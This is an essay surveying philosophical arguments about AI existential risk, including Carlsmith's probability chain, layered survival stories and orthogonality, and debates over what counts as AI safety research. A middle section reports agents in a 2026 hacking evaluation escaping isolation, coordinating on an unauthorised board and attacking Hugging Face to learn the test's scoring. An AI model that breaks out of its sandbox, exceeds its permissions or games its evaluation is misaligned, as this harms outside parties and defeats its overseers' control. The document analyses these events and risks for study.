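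Other believers jump from real problems, such as job losses, to machines with minds of their own, without explaining how software that can park a car would become one. The remaining defence is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi replies that growth which looks exponential often levels off, and cites a joke in *The Economist* that if farmed turkeys kept getting heavier at the same rate, they would be as big as people in 150 years. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) added that Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence. He compared existing smart technologies to climbing a tree to get to the moon, arguing that they are not a step towards full AI.

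His other church, the AItheists, argues that computers only manipulate symbols according to rules, so they cannot think and AI is nothing to worry about. Floridi accepts much of this, including the claim that machines understand nothing, but rejects the conclusion. Software without understanding has already changed privacy, friendship, policing and political power. He thinks the danger comes from people who misuse the technology. His title therefore puns on HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, by using H.A.L. to stand for Humanity At Large.

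Swoboda and colleagues discuss a general form of this last claim, which they call the "Argument from Human Frailty". The argument gives good reason to pay attention to the people who build and use AI, but not to dismiss existential risk. If a government used AI to destroy civilisation, the fact that humans gave the orders would not make the risk any smaller.

Floridi's own observations also weaken his reassurance. He stresses that a phone can beat a chess master while being no cleverer than a toaster. If a machine doesn't need understanding to win at chess, it may not need any to break into a bank's computers or to keep people from switching it off. His arguments work best against the view that machines will become dangerous by gaining consciousness.

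Some of Floridi's evidence is also out of date. In 2016 he cited a program that had won a consolation prize in a yearly chatbot contest. A judge told it that a car did not fit into a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Current chatbots handle such questions easily. Floridi had also promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the contest's gold medal before July 2018. No program did, but ChatGPT came out only four years later.

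He did not change his mind after ChatGPT was released. In a later interview, he said that talk of superintelligence had got worse and no longer had anything to do with science, because the people making the claims gave no margin of error or timeline. He described a chess program that keeps playing while the building burns. He still thought that programs like ChatGPT only process symbols, and compared them to a dishwasher, which gets plates as clean as he does by an entirely different method. He now describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that it can act successfully in the world but understands nothing. He also suspected the motives of executives who warn about their own products, and cited the lack of clean water for 800 million people as another example of an existential risk.

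### Vallor on "superhuman" machines

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at Edinburgh, makes a different objection in *The AI Mirror* (2024), where she compares AI systems to mirrors. A language model produces answers from patterns in what people have written, much as a mirror produces an image of a face, and neither contains a second person. In an essay for *Noema* the same year, she argued that the word "superhuman" makes sense only if being human consists in performing tasks, so that a machine that performs them faster or better exceeds humans. In her view, this leaves out most of what matters in a human life, such as caring about other people and taking responsibility for what one does.

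Vallor worries that people will accept this description of themselves. Suppose a hospital's managers judge nurses only by how many patients they process and how accurately they fill in charts. A machine may soon beat the nurses on both measures, and the managers may conclude that they have found a better nurse. They can make this mistake even if the machine works as intended, because they have forgotten what nursing is. Vallor does use the word "existential", but in the sense of the existentialist philosophers. She fears that people will give up making their own lives and choices, and let systems trained on the past make them instead.

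Much of this is compatible with safety philosophy. A system could lack everything Vallor values in people and still outmanoeuvre them, because winning a conflict is a task. Her criticism is stronger against writers who infer "a higher form of intelligence" from "better at most tasks", and then assume that the higher form should naturally be in charge.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Grba (2025) combines several of these criticisms in an attack on existential risk studies. He complains that Bostrom explains how a superintelligent program might take over the world but not how it would come to exist. This is unfair, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a chapter on possible routes to superintelligence. Grba also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but in Bostrom's argument power is only an intermediate goal.

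### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Safety philosophers answer the charge that they only ever say "if" or "could" by breaking the "if" into steps and giving each step a probability. The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report he released in 2021. It concerns AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand their own situation well enough to see what would give them power over people, and outperform the best humans at some important tasks. These systems don't have to be conscious or superintelligent. Carlsmith estimated how likely each step was to happen by 2070, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

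| Step | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
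| This goes so far that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 0.0514, which he rounded to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The original figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how such an argument works.

Because Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps, the total changes in proportion to each one. If the third step is 80% likely instead of 40%, the total doubles to 10.3%. If it is 10% likely, the total falls to 1.3%. Someone who is certain that people will be able to build these systems, but accepts Carlsmith's other figures, arrives at 7.9%. Small disagreements also compound. A reader who is ten percentage points more sceptical than Carlsmith about every step gets 1.6%, and one who is ten points more worried (treating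 the last step as certain) gets 12.7%. These two readers differ by at most 20 percentage points on any single step, but the second thinks the catastrophe is about eight times as likely as the first does.

Actual disagreements are much larger. Several reviewers of the report gave their own estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on alignment, put it above 77%.

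Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky think that chains of this kind produce numbers that are too low. When people estimate the fifth step, they are supposed to assume that the first four have already happened. AI systems would then have done a trillion dollars of damage despite everything developers did to prevent it, so the chance of things getting still worse should be high. Most people find this hard to imagine consistently, and they keep answering for a world that looks like the present. An argument can then look improbable simply because someone has split it into many steps.

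Sceptics object that no evidence supports the inputs. Although it takes the risks seriously, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. Each estimate reflects one person's opinion about how fast AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope. There are no past cases to check it against. "Doom" can also mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of power, so two people who both say 10% may be estimating the probability of different outcomes.

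These are good reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement, but the method is still useful because the chain shows where people disagree. Floridi would probably reject the first step, and Thorstad would probably reject much of it. Someone who trusts engineers to solve alignment would reject the third. Carlsmith also named a year, so Floridi's complaint that nobody supplies a timeline does not apply to him. However, he gave no margin of error and could hardly have calculated one.

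### What would have to go right

Carlsmith still has to persuade his readers of every step. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to give this work to the other side. They ask how humanity could survive, and find four main ways:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau).
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so (a cultural plateau).
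- Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity (alignment).
- Some of the systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them (oversight).

They compare these to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and a disaster happens only if it passes through a hole in every slice. They argue that anyone who dismisses the danger is relying on at least one slice and should have to say which.

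Each of the four has its own difficulties. A technical plateau would have to occur despite the money and talent going into AI research and its success so far. A ban would need every country to agree, though each would gain by ignoring it. Alignment has to succeed despite conflicts over resources and people's plans to control AI, which a powerful system might resist. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, the timescale Cappelen and colleagues consider. Even if the chance of disaster were only 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

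They estimate the overall risk by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They use several invented characters to show how much the answer can vary.

| Character | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
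| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"Destroyed" is a loose word here. It also covers a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5% and that only an unreasonable optimist could put it much lower. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will save humanity, the remaining 20% has to go through alignment and oversight, and these must succeed at least 75% of the time to keep the total at or below 5%. The range can also be very wide. If each layer's chance of success lies somewhere between 5% and 25%, the risk lies between about 32% and 81%. (An early draft gives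 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316.)

This is the same arithmetic as Carlsmith's, but with the burden of proof reversed. One of his steps comes true when one of their layers fails, and both multiply probabilities to get the risk. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, the philosopher Vredenburgh (2025) says the method reverses the usual reasoning by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what might save it. She welcomes this because it makes people think about ways of being saved that they might otherwise miss. Nordmann had accused Bostrom of the same reversal in 2007.

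The reversal is fair to people who say confidently that nothing can go wrong, because anyone who predicts a plateau is making a forecast and ought to defend it like any other. It is less fair to people who have no view, because nobody can list every way the future might turn out well, and this model counts any way missing from the list as destruction. The result also depends on how finely one divides the layers. Giving each layer an even chance, which sounds modest, produces a risk of 25% if the same hopes are divided into two layers, 6.25% with four, and 0.4% with eight.

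Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that if people have no idea how reliable the layers are, the relations between the layers make the probability of doom higher than it first appears. He also separates risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, from uncertainty. In his view, any estimate of doom involves uncertainty about both what people will be able to do and what could happen. For example, there could be a fifth layer that nobody has thought of.

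Another critic, Rory Svarc, defended the alignment story. Cappelen and colleagues replied that people might be unable to deter systems vastly more powerful than themselves, and that over thousands of years even ordinary states could cause an extinction-level catastrophe. But if, as in the second reply, the period is long enough for almost anything to destroy humanity, a high total risk is less informative about AI in particular and little help in deciding what anyone should do this decade.

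### Doubts within analytic philosophy

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from philosophers who share the safety philosophers' training and methods. Thorstad, who gave the tiny estimate above, used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which researched longtermism and effective altruism. His paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) examines I. J. Good's idea that machines designing better machines would set off an intelligence explosion.

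Thorstad's main doubt about an intelligence explosion is how hard the later improvements would be. Suppose the first doubling of an AI system's research ability takes a year, after which the system works twice as fast. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third about seven, and in theory the system's ability doubles without limit within four years. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes a year and a half and the third more than two years, so progress slows down even though the system keeps getting better. Whether an explosion happens depends on which case is closer to the truth.

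He thinks the evidence favours the slower case, because good ideas become harder to find. Economists have calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, that hardware runs into physical limits, and that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. He believes a claim as extraordinary as Good's needs strong evidence, and he finds the arguments of Bostrom and David Chalmers too thin.

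This is the kind of criticism Nordmann asked for, since it tests the "if" against evidence about actual research. But it does not refute the other arguments. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, and Cappelen and colleagues say that systems of roughly human ability could be enough to threaten humanity. The figures on chips also describe research done by humans. Good asked what happens when researchers can be manufactured, and the history of chips can only partly settle that.

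In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon challenged a different part of Bostrom's argument. Bostrom needs AI to become far more intelligent than people in general, and he needs intelligence to be independent of goals. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" means something different in each premise. To surpass people in general, they argue, a system must be able to do what people do, which includes questioning whether a goal is worth pursuing. A system that can only find means to a fixed end fits the orthogonality thesis but lacks this ability. So either the system is not generally superintelligent or its goals are open to revision, and Bostrom's argument can't assume both general superintelligence and fixed goals.

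Olle Häggström replied that the argument still holds. A system might be able to think about ethics, and even to predict what a wise person would say about its goal, without having any reason to change that goal. It would judge any change by its present goal, because that is the standard it has. A swindler who understands why fraud is wrong and goes on defrauding people is a partial parallel.

Müller and Cannon could answer that some swindlers do reform after thinking about their lives, so reflection sometimes changes what a person wants. That seems right, but it is not very reassuring unless reflection leads nearly every powerful system towards goals people can live with, and the distinction between two kinds of intelligence does not show that it does. The distinction does show that orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, not about how often intelligence and bad goals would go together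 in systems that people actually train.

### Slow damage and the near future

Most of these arguments are about one decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that they leave out accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions feed into one another and gradually push society past critical thresholds. For instance, faked videos weaken trust in the news, automated surveillance weakens political opposition, and AI-assisted attacks make electricity and banking less reliable. Society might recover from any one of these, but after years of all of them together, a shock that it would once have survived could cause a permanent collapse.

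If she is right, work on misinformation or surveillance is also work on existential risk, and digital ethicists have been doing some of it all along. Vredenburgh uses the distinction to criticize *AI Survival Stories*. She suspects that its model leaves out gradual mechanisms because many people in AI safety picture the threat as a sudden event, and says that including gradual mechanisms would make the model more complicated. This seems right, since Cappelen and colleagues define oversight as detecting and disabling systems that aim to destroy humanity, which would not stop many ordinary systems from each doing a little damage without that aim.

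Accumulative risk is still speculative. Its parts all exist today, so it meets Nordmann's test better than a superintelligence does, but it also requires them to combine into something permanent. Societies have survived long periods of propaganda, economic crisis and war. Anyone who predicts an irreversible collapse has to explain why people would fail to repair the damage this time, which may be harder than explaining how a hostile machine could win.

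In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), Seth Lazar concentrates on what generative AI is likely to change within five to ten years. He distinguishes this focus from that of two groups of critics, one of which says that generative AI only repeats the faults of older systems, while the other looks past it to a perhaps distant threat to humanity. His main subject is agents built around language models. Lazar calls this kind of work anticipatory ethics. Its questions include what happens to friendship when a company can sell companions, and who governs a market in which people's agents negotiate with one another.

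This approach keeps what was useful in both Nordmann and Roache. The technology has to be a short step from something that already works, but philosophers do not have to wait until companies have sold it to millions of people. The limit of five to ten years is a judgement, however, and it can fail in either direction. It would exclude a catastrophe that is twenty years away but needs twenty years of preparation. And when AI develops quickly, a technology that an ethicist describes as near-future may be in use before her article is published.

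### The agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 a risk that Lazar and the safety philosophers had both written about stopped being speculative. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

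Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

These events bear directly on loss of control. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They apparently did it because information about the scoring would help them with their task, which is close to what Bostrom meant by intermediate goals. This idea, which critics could for years say came from thought experiments, now also has a documented case in which hundreds of agents worked together. By Nordmann's own standard, a philosopher who writes about agents that exceed their instructions is no longer practising speculative ethics.

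The incidents also fit parts of the critics' case. The agents needed no consciousness or superhuman wisdom, so Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence" describes them about as well as anything in Bostrom's work. People had chosen to test hacking skills on systems whose barriers failed, and in Anthropic's case people had configured the tests badly. A digital ethicist would ask who approved the arrangements, who compensates the companies that were attacked, and why an outside organisation had to bear the risk of somebody else's experiment. These questions about responsibility would matter even if every later agent behaved perfectly.

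Getting from these incidents to extinction takes a much longer inference. The incidents give some support to the third step in Carlsmith's chain and show on a small scale what the fourth would look like. But the fourth step requires a trillion dollars of damage, and the fifth requires that humanity never recovers its power. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so they were supposed to attack computers, and their error was attacking the wrong target. Their behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency to seek power than it would be in an agent asked to book flights.

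*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a way to keep the two questions apart. It divides the probability of an existential outcome into the part that comes through a large AI catastrophe and the part that comes without one, for example through a gradual loss of human power. The first part depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how likely it is that humanity never recovers. Suppose someone thought before July that such a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 5% chance of being permanent. If the incidents persuade her that the catastrophe is twice as likely, her estimate of the risk by this route rises from 0.5% to 1%. She has learned nothing new about the 5%, which depends on things like how many people would survive and whether they could rebuild.

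The response to the attack is also evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company found out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Oversight worked in that people discovered what had happened and moved to contain it, but about a week late. Cappelen and colleagues had also suggested that accidents might save humanity by frightening it into a ban, and even that safety researchers should consider how to make use of them. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, which it started again on 28 August. One company's pause is far from the worldwide ban in their story, but it does show that an accident can interrupt development.

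By September the estimates had become news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, published his reasons for resigning and millions of people learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Most of them saw these figures without the premises behind them, so they could not tell whether 10% referred to everyone dying or to people surviving with little control over decisions.

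## What counts as AI safety research

"Safety" causes as much confusion in these debates as "doom" does. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) compares two American policy texts that use the word. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is mostly about keeping harms such as discrimination within acceptable limits, with independent audits as a check. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, was mainly about preventing mass casualties and enormous financial losses. A system could therefore meet the standards of one text and still cause the harms the other addresses. For example, software that rejected every older job applicant could have complied with SB 1047.

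The definition affects careers as well as laws. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, which research they take seriously, and whom governments consult as experts. The effects are larger once the field has its own journals, funders and departments. Suppose a ministry wants AI safety researchers to advise it on a law about chatbots. If the official choosing them thinks that safety means preventing catastrophe, an expert on chatbots and privacy will not be chosen. She could miss out on a university post in AI safety for the same reason.

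### Where the label came from

David Krueger, who was a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, belongs to the community that worries that AI could cause human extinction. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he writes that this community adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015 to gain legitimacy, because the phrase also covered uncontroversial problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which set much of the field's early technical agenda.

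The plan partly worked, but the phrase then lost its specific meaning. Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. People had popularised the latter term to keep the original concern distinct. Others switched to "alignment". According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, they wanted a name for the hard technical problem of building a system that people could trust to do a task without acting against them. The connotations of the two names have since reversed again. A researcher recently told Krueger that they just did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

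Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on the Blueprint, remembers it differently. She told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that academics and companies' trust and safety teams did the first work on safe algorithmic systems and always understood safety broadly. She said the British government tried in 2023 to narrow the meaning of safety to technical questions about future systems. Both histories could be right if Krueger is describing the use of the phrase "AI safety" and Nelson is describing the research itself. Albergotti supports Krueger about the phrase, writing that for most of the previous decade a small group concerned with catastrophe used it, while people who studied bias or surveillance thought of themselves as working in separate fields.

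Engineers had a concept of safety long before either group. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety science, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Measured against this definition, the paper treats both systemic injustice and human extinction as new kinds of harm. It compares this change to the broadening of "bullying", which in the 1970s meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker ones and now also covers adults at work and people online. Safety has similarly expanded to cover new kinds of harm and also milder ones, such as the anxiety a chatbot can cause. Extinction is a doubtful example of a new kind, since the engineers' concept always covered death. A better example is humanity surviving but losing control over its future, which an engineering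 failure such as a bridge collapse can't cause.

### The case against a purely technical agenda

In July 2023, Seth Lazar and Nelson argued for a broad view of safety in a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* Britain was then planning its AI Safety Summit and had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on AI models. Lazar and Nelson thought that research priorities were forming around a technical agenda that could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. They wrote that years of research had shown that unchecked digital technologies serve the pursuit of power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and they therefore counted protecting those values as part of making AI safe.

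Suppose a benefits office introduces a chatbot that answers 98% of eligibility questions correctly. If 50,000 people each asked it one question a year, 1,000 of them would get a wrong answer. A technical team would try to improve its accuracy. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask what happens to the people who get wrong answers. If the office has closed the counter where a clerk used to catch such mistakes, reopening it might prevent more harm than training the chatbot further.

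This way of thinking can also change technical work. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, but a rater may approve of an answer that later turns out badly. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes a method in which raters judge an exchange only after experiencing its consequences.

The editorial's "only" is reasonable if a sociotechnical approach includes technical research. If the approach replaced technical research, it would fail, because studying an office can't show whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Technical research alone would also be insufficient, as The Conversation's *What is AI alignment?* argues, because a superintelligent system could meet the goal of not causing extinction and still do immense harm.

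In November 2023 Lazar also co-organised a meeting between the two sides, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). By then official bodies were using similar language. NIST, the American standards agency, was calling AI systems "inherently socio-technical" in January 2023, and the British institute wanted "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding the risks. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026), which still cites the editorial, quotes both. As Fearnley and Habli note, the British institute also counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. Its stated conception was therefore broader than Nelson said, though it may still have spent nearly all its time testing for dangerous capabilities.

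### The Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini, philosophers at Stanford and Rutgers, think there is a gap between what the whole field of AI safety professes and what it does. They defend a definition they call the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes research on bias, misinformation, privacy and the use of artists' work without their consent, as well as AI-assisted terrorism and systems that pursue goals of their own.

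Many safety researchers would probably agree with the definition if asked. To explain how they can agree and still not follow it, Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A manifest concept is the one people believe they are applying, and an operative concept is the one they apply in practice. A landlord might believe that a good tenant is anyone who pays the rent, yet turn down every applicant with children. His operative concept of a good tenant excludes these families even though his manifest concept includes them.

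Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the manifest concept of AI safety in general definitions of the field. Wikipedia, for example, describes a field that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, but adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Similarly, a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defines safety research as making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, but emphasises long-term and extreme risks. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, gives the danger to civilisation as the main reason it exists. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the idea behind such statements the Catastrophic Conception, according to which AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems.

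They also describe an Engineering Conception, which counts a project only if it uses safety engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. Their main example is a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. It is an awkward example of a narrow definition, because Weidinger and colleagues wanted safety engineering to unite the ethics and safety communities. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* also notes that sociotechnical methods have a long history in safety engineering. The definition would still exclude Bostrom's general arguments about intelligent agents, and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to build them.

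Most of this evidence is what people say about their field. Decisions, such as which papers a safety conference rejected as off topic, would be better evidence for an operative concept. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also have to interpret some of their sources. For example, they take the researcher Richard Ngo's phrase "AGI safety" to mean the whole field, though he could have meant a specialised part of it concerned with artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's). Their description is plausible and Albergotti's account fits it, but they have not measured how common the narrow usage is.

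### What the concept is for

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask what people ought to mean by "AI safety". This is conceptual engineering, the practice of assessing and improving concepts. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto. Herman Cappelen, who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, has written a book on conceptual engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a good concept of AI safety should explain why the research programmes that everyone regards as AI safety belong to one field, and should help to reduce the harm AI causes.

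AI safety research is hard to define because it includes both philosophical work on whether any agent would have reason to seek power and technical work on detecting unusual inputs. Their common aim is to prevent harm. Limiting the definition to preventing catastrophe would be too narrow, since most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and applies to ordinary harms as well. For example, the text developers train a language model on can lead it to produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb. A definition based on engineering methods would leave out the philosophical work, since engineering cannot settle whether intelligent agents in general tend to seek power. A definition wider than harm prevention would include projects with nothing obvious in common.

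For the second job, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects and chooses expert advisers only by how much they can do to reduce harm from AI. The second considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third considers only work that uses engineering methods. They expect the second and third communities to do worse than the first, because both automatically pass over some work that might prevent a great deal of harm. They also expect the community concerned with catastrophe to favour insiders. If two teams ran similar experiments on a current model, only a team that connected its results to future systems would count as doing safety research. Companies could also talk about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation.

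The comparison is not quite fair. The first community does well because it ranks projects by merit, and a definition cannot guarantee that. Researchers could accept the Safety Conception and still award grants based on fashion or friendship. A narrow community also does no damage if others cover the remaining problems, as when cardiologists leave most diseases to other doctors. The argument also needs the premise that the label "AI safety" attracts money and political access that ethicists cannot get under another name. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the field as increasingly influential with policymakers and popular with grantmakers, and if they are right, it matters a good deal who may use the label.

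They want research on social harms to appear at the same conferences and in the same publications as research on catastrophic harms. They also think AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that safety funders should consider applications that do not mention catastrophe.

### An audit, a deception test and a study of data workers

Three projects show where the definitions differ. One team audits hiring software for bias, another tests whether a model deceives its users, and a sociologist interviews the people who label violent images for AI companies.

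| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of hiring software | In | Out | In, if the auditors use engineering methods |
| Test for deception | In | In, if the team connects the result to catastrophic risk from future systems | In |
| Interviews with data workers | In, if the aim is to reduce harm to them | Out | Probably out |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say a safety evaluation might cover harm to data workers, because the Safety Conception includes harm done while a system is still in development. But if the sociologist asked whether the workers should have a say in what companies build, the study would probably not count as safety research, since this is a question about power. Similarly, measuring how many qualified older applicants the audited software rejects, so that the company can fix it, is safety research, but asking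 what explanation the company owes those applicants may not be.

Whether a study counts as AI safety research can therefore depend on the researcher's purpose, even when the data are the same. Two sociologists could conduct identical interviews, and only the one who set out to reduce harm would be doing AI safety research. This resembles the favouritism that Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise in the Catastrophic Conception.

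### What peer-reviewed safety papers study

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 2,666. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to a narrow use, which left 383, or about 14% of the total.

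These 383 papers fall into eight groups by the kind of risk they address. The largest group covers noise and outliers, for example an image classifier that fails when a photograph is blurred. The next largest are, in order, inadequate monitoring, systems whose designers misunderstood or misstated their purpose, and weak control, which includes agents whose goals diverge from what people want. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contains the papers directly about existential risk, along with work on machines that modify themselves or resist correction. Only a very small fraction of the papers deal explicitly with extinction, according to *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025). About two thirds propose or test ways of reducing a risk.

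The Catastrophic Conception is clearly a poor description of this literature, but the search also affected the result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so searching for it would inevitably return papers on noisy data, and excluding those with no safety motive only partly corrects for this. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out most preprints and the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people worried about catastrophe do much of their writing. Their search covered nothing published after 1 November 2023.

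The review also gives ethicists less support than its title suggests. Privacy comes up under monitoring and misstated purposes, but none of the eight categories is bias or discrimination, and the search terms did not include "fair" or "bias". Most of the breadth it found is within engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the tradition that made aircraft and nuclear power safer, a view close to the Engineering Conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject. All four still want the field open to people with no interest in extinction risk.

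Kasirzadeh considers the objection that fixes for today's systems will not work for a superintelligence. She replies that aircraft inspections also improved gradually, as people learned from failures over decades. The analogy holds when people remain to learn from a failure, as they always have in aviation, but safety philosophers worry most about a failure that would leave nobody to learn from it.

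### Separate names for separate problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that he wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making sure banks' AI systems give fair loans, because the risks are different and people should think about them differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute similarly advised people worried about deepfakes to talk about deepfakes. Albergotti agrees, and compares the wide definition to making the American workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well.

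However, separate names do not require separate fields. Leukaemia and breast cancer have different specialists, who can still publish in the same journals and learn from one another's trials. "Existential safety" could likewise name a speciality within AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. They and Yudkowsky could agree on the names and still disagree about whether existential safety specialists should share conferences and funders with other AI safety specialists.

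Yudkowsky also guessed that people in the field of AI bias were broadening the term to end efforts to prevent human extinction. But according to Krueger's history, the first people to broaden it were themselves worried about extinction. The guess also doesn't fit Kirk-Giannini, who has co-written work on the arguments for catastrophic risk.

The wide definition may also do political harm. In 2024, some people in the industry feared that if safety included the ethnic mix of an image generator's pictures, conservatives would equate "AI safety" with "woke AI", and that work on preventing bioweapons would suffer too. Krueger thinks the Trump administration and technology interests did use this association to dismiss worries about unemployment and extinction, and that some organisations began to speak of "AI security" instead. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute. Krueger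 is not sure how well the tactic worked, and a narrower definition might not have prevented it, because developers were already trying to remove racial and gender bias from chatbots and critics could have attacked that work under any name.

### The ethicists' fear of absorption

Some critics on the other side fear that "safety" will absorb their subject. In a speech around the time of the British summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said that policymakers must address the full range of AI risks, to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Many people applauded her for mentioning present harms, but Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, noticed that she had still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Chen, the policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, worried that this framing would narrow the range of solutions and leave out the economic interests behind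 the technology.

The Safety Conception gives ethicists some reason to worry. If a city used software that detected benefit fraud without ever making a mistake, residents might still object that no elected body approved it, or that the city watches only its poorer citizens this closely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, so these objections would fall largely outside AI safety. They also say that safety research usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and measurable. A philosopher who doubts that anyone can measure fairness would therefore often fall outside the field too.

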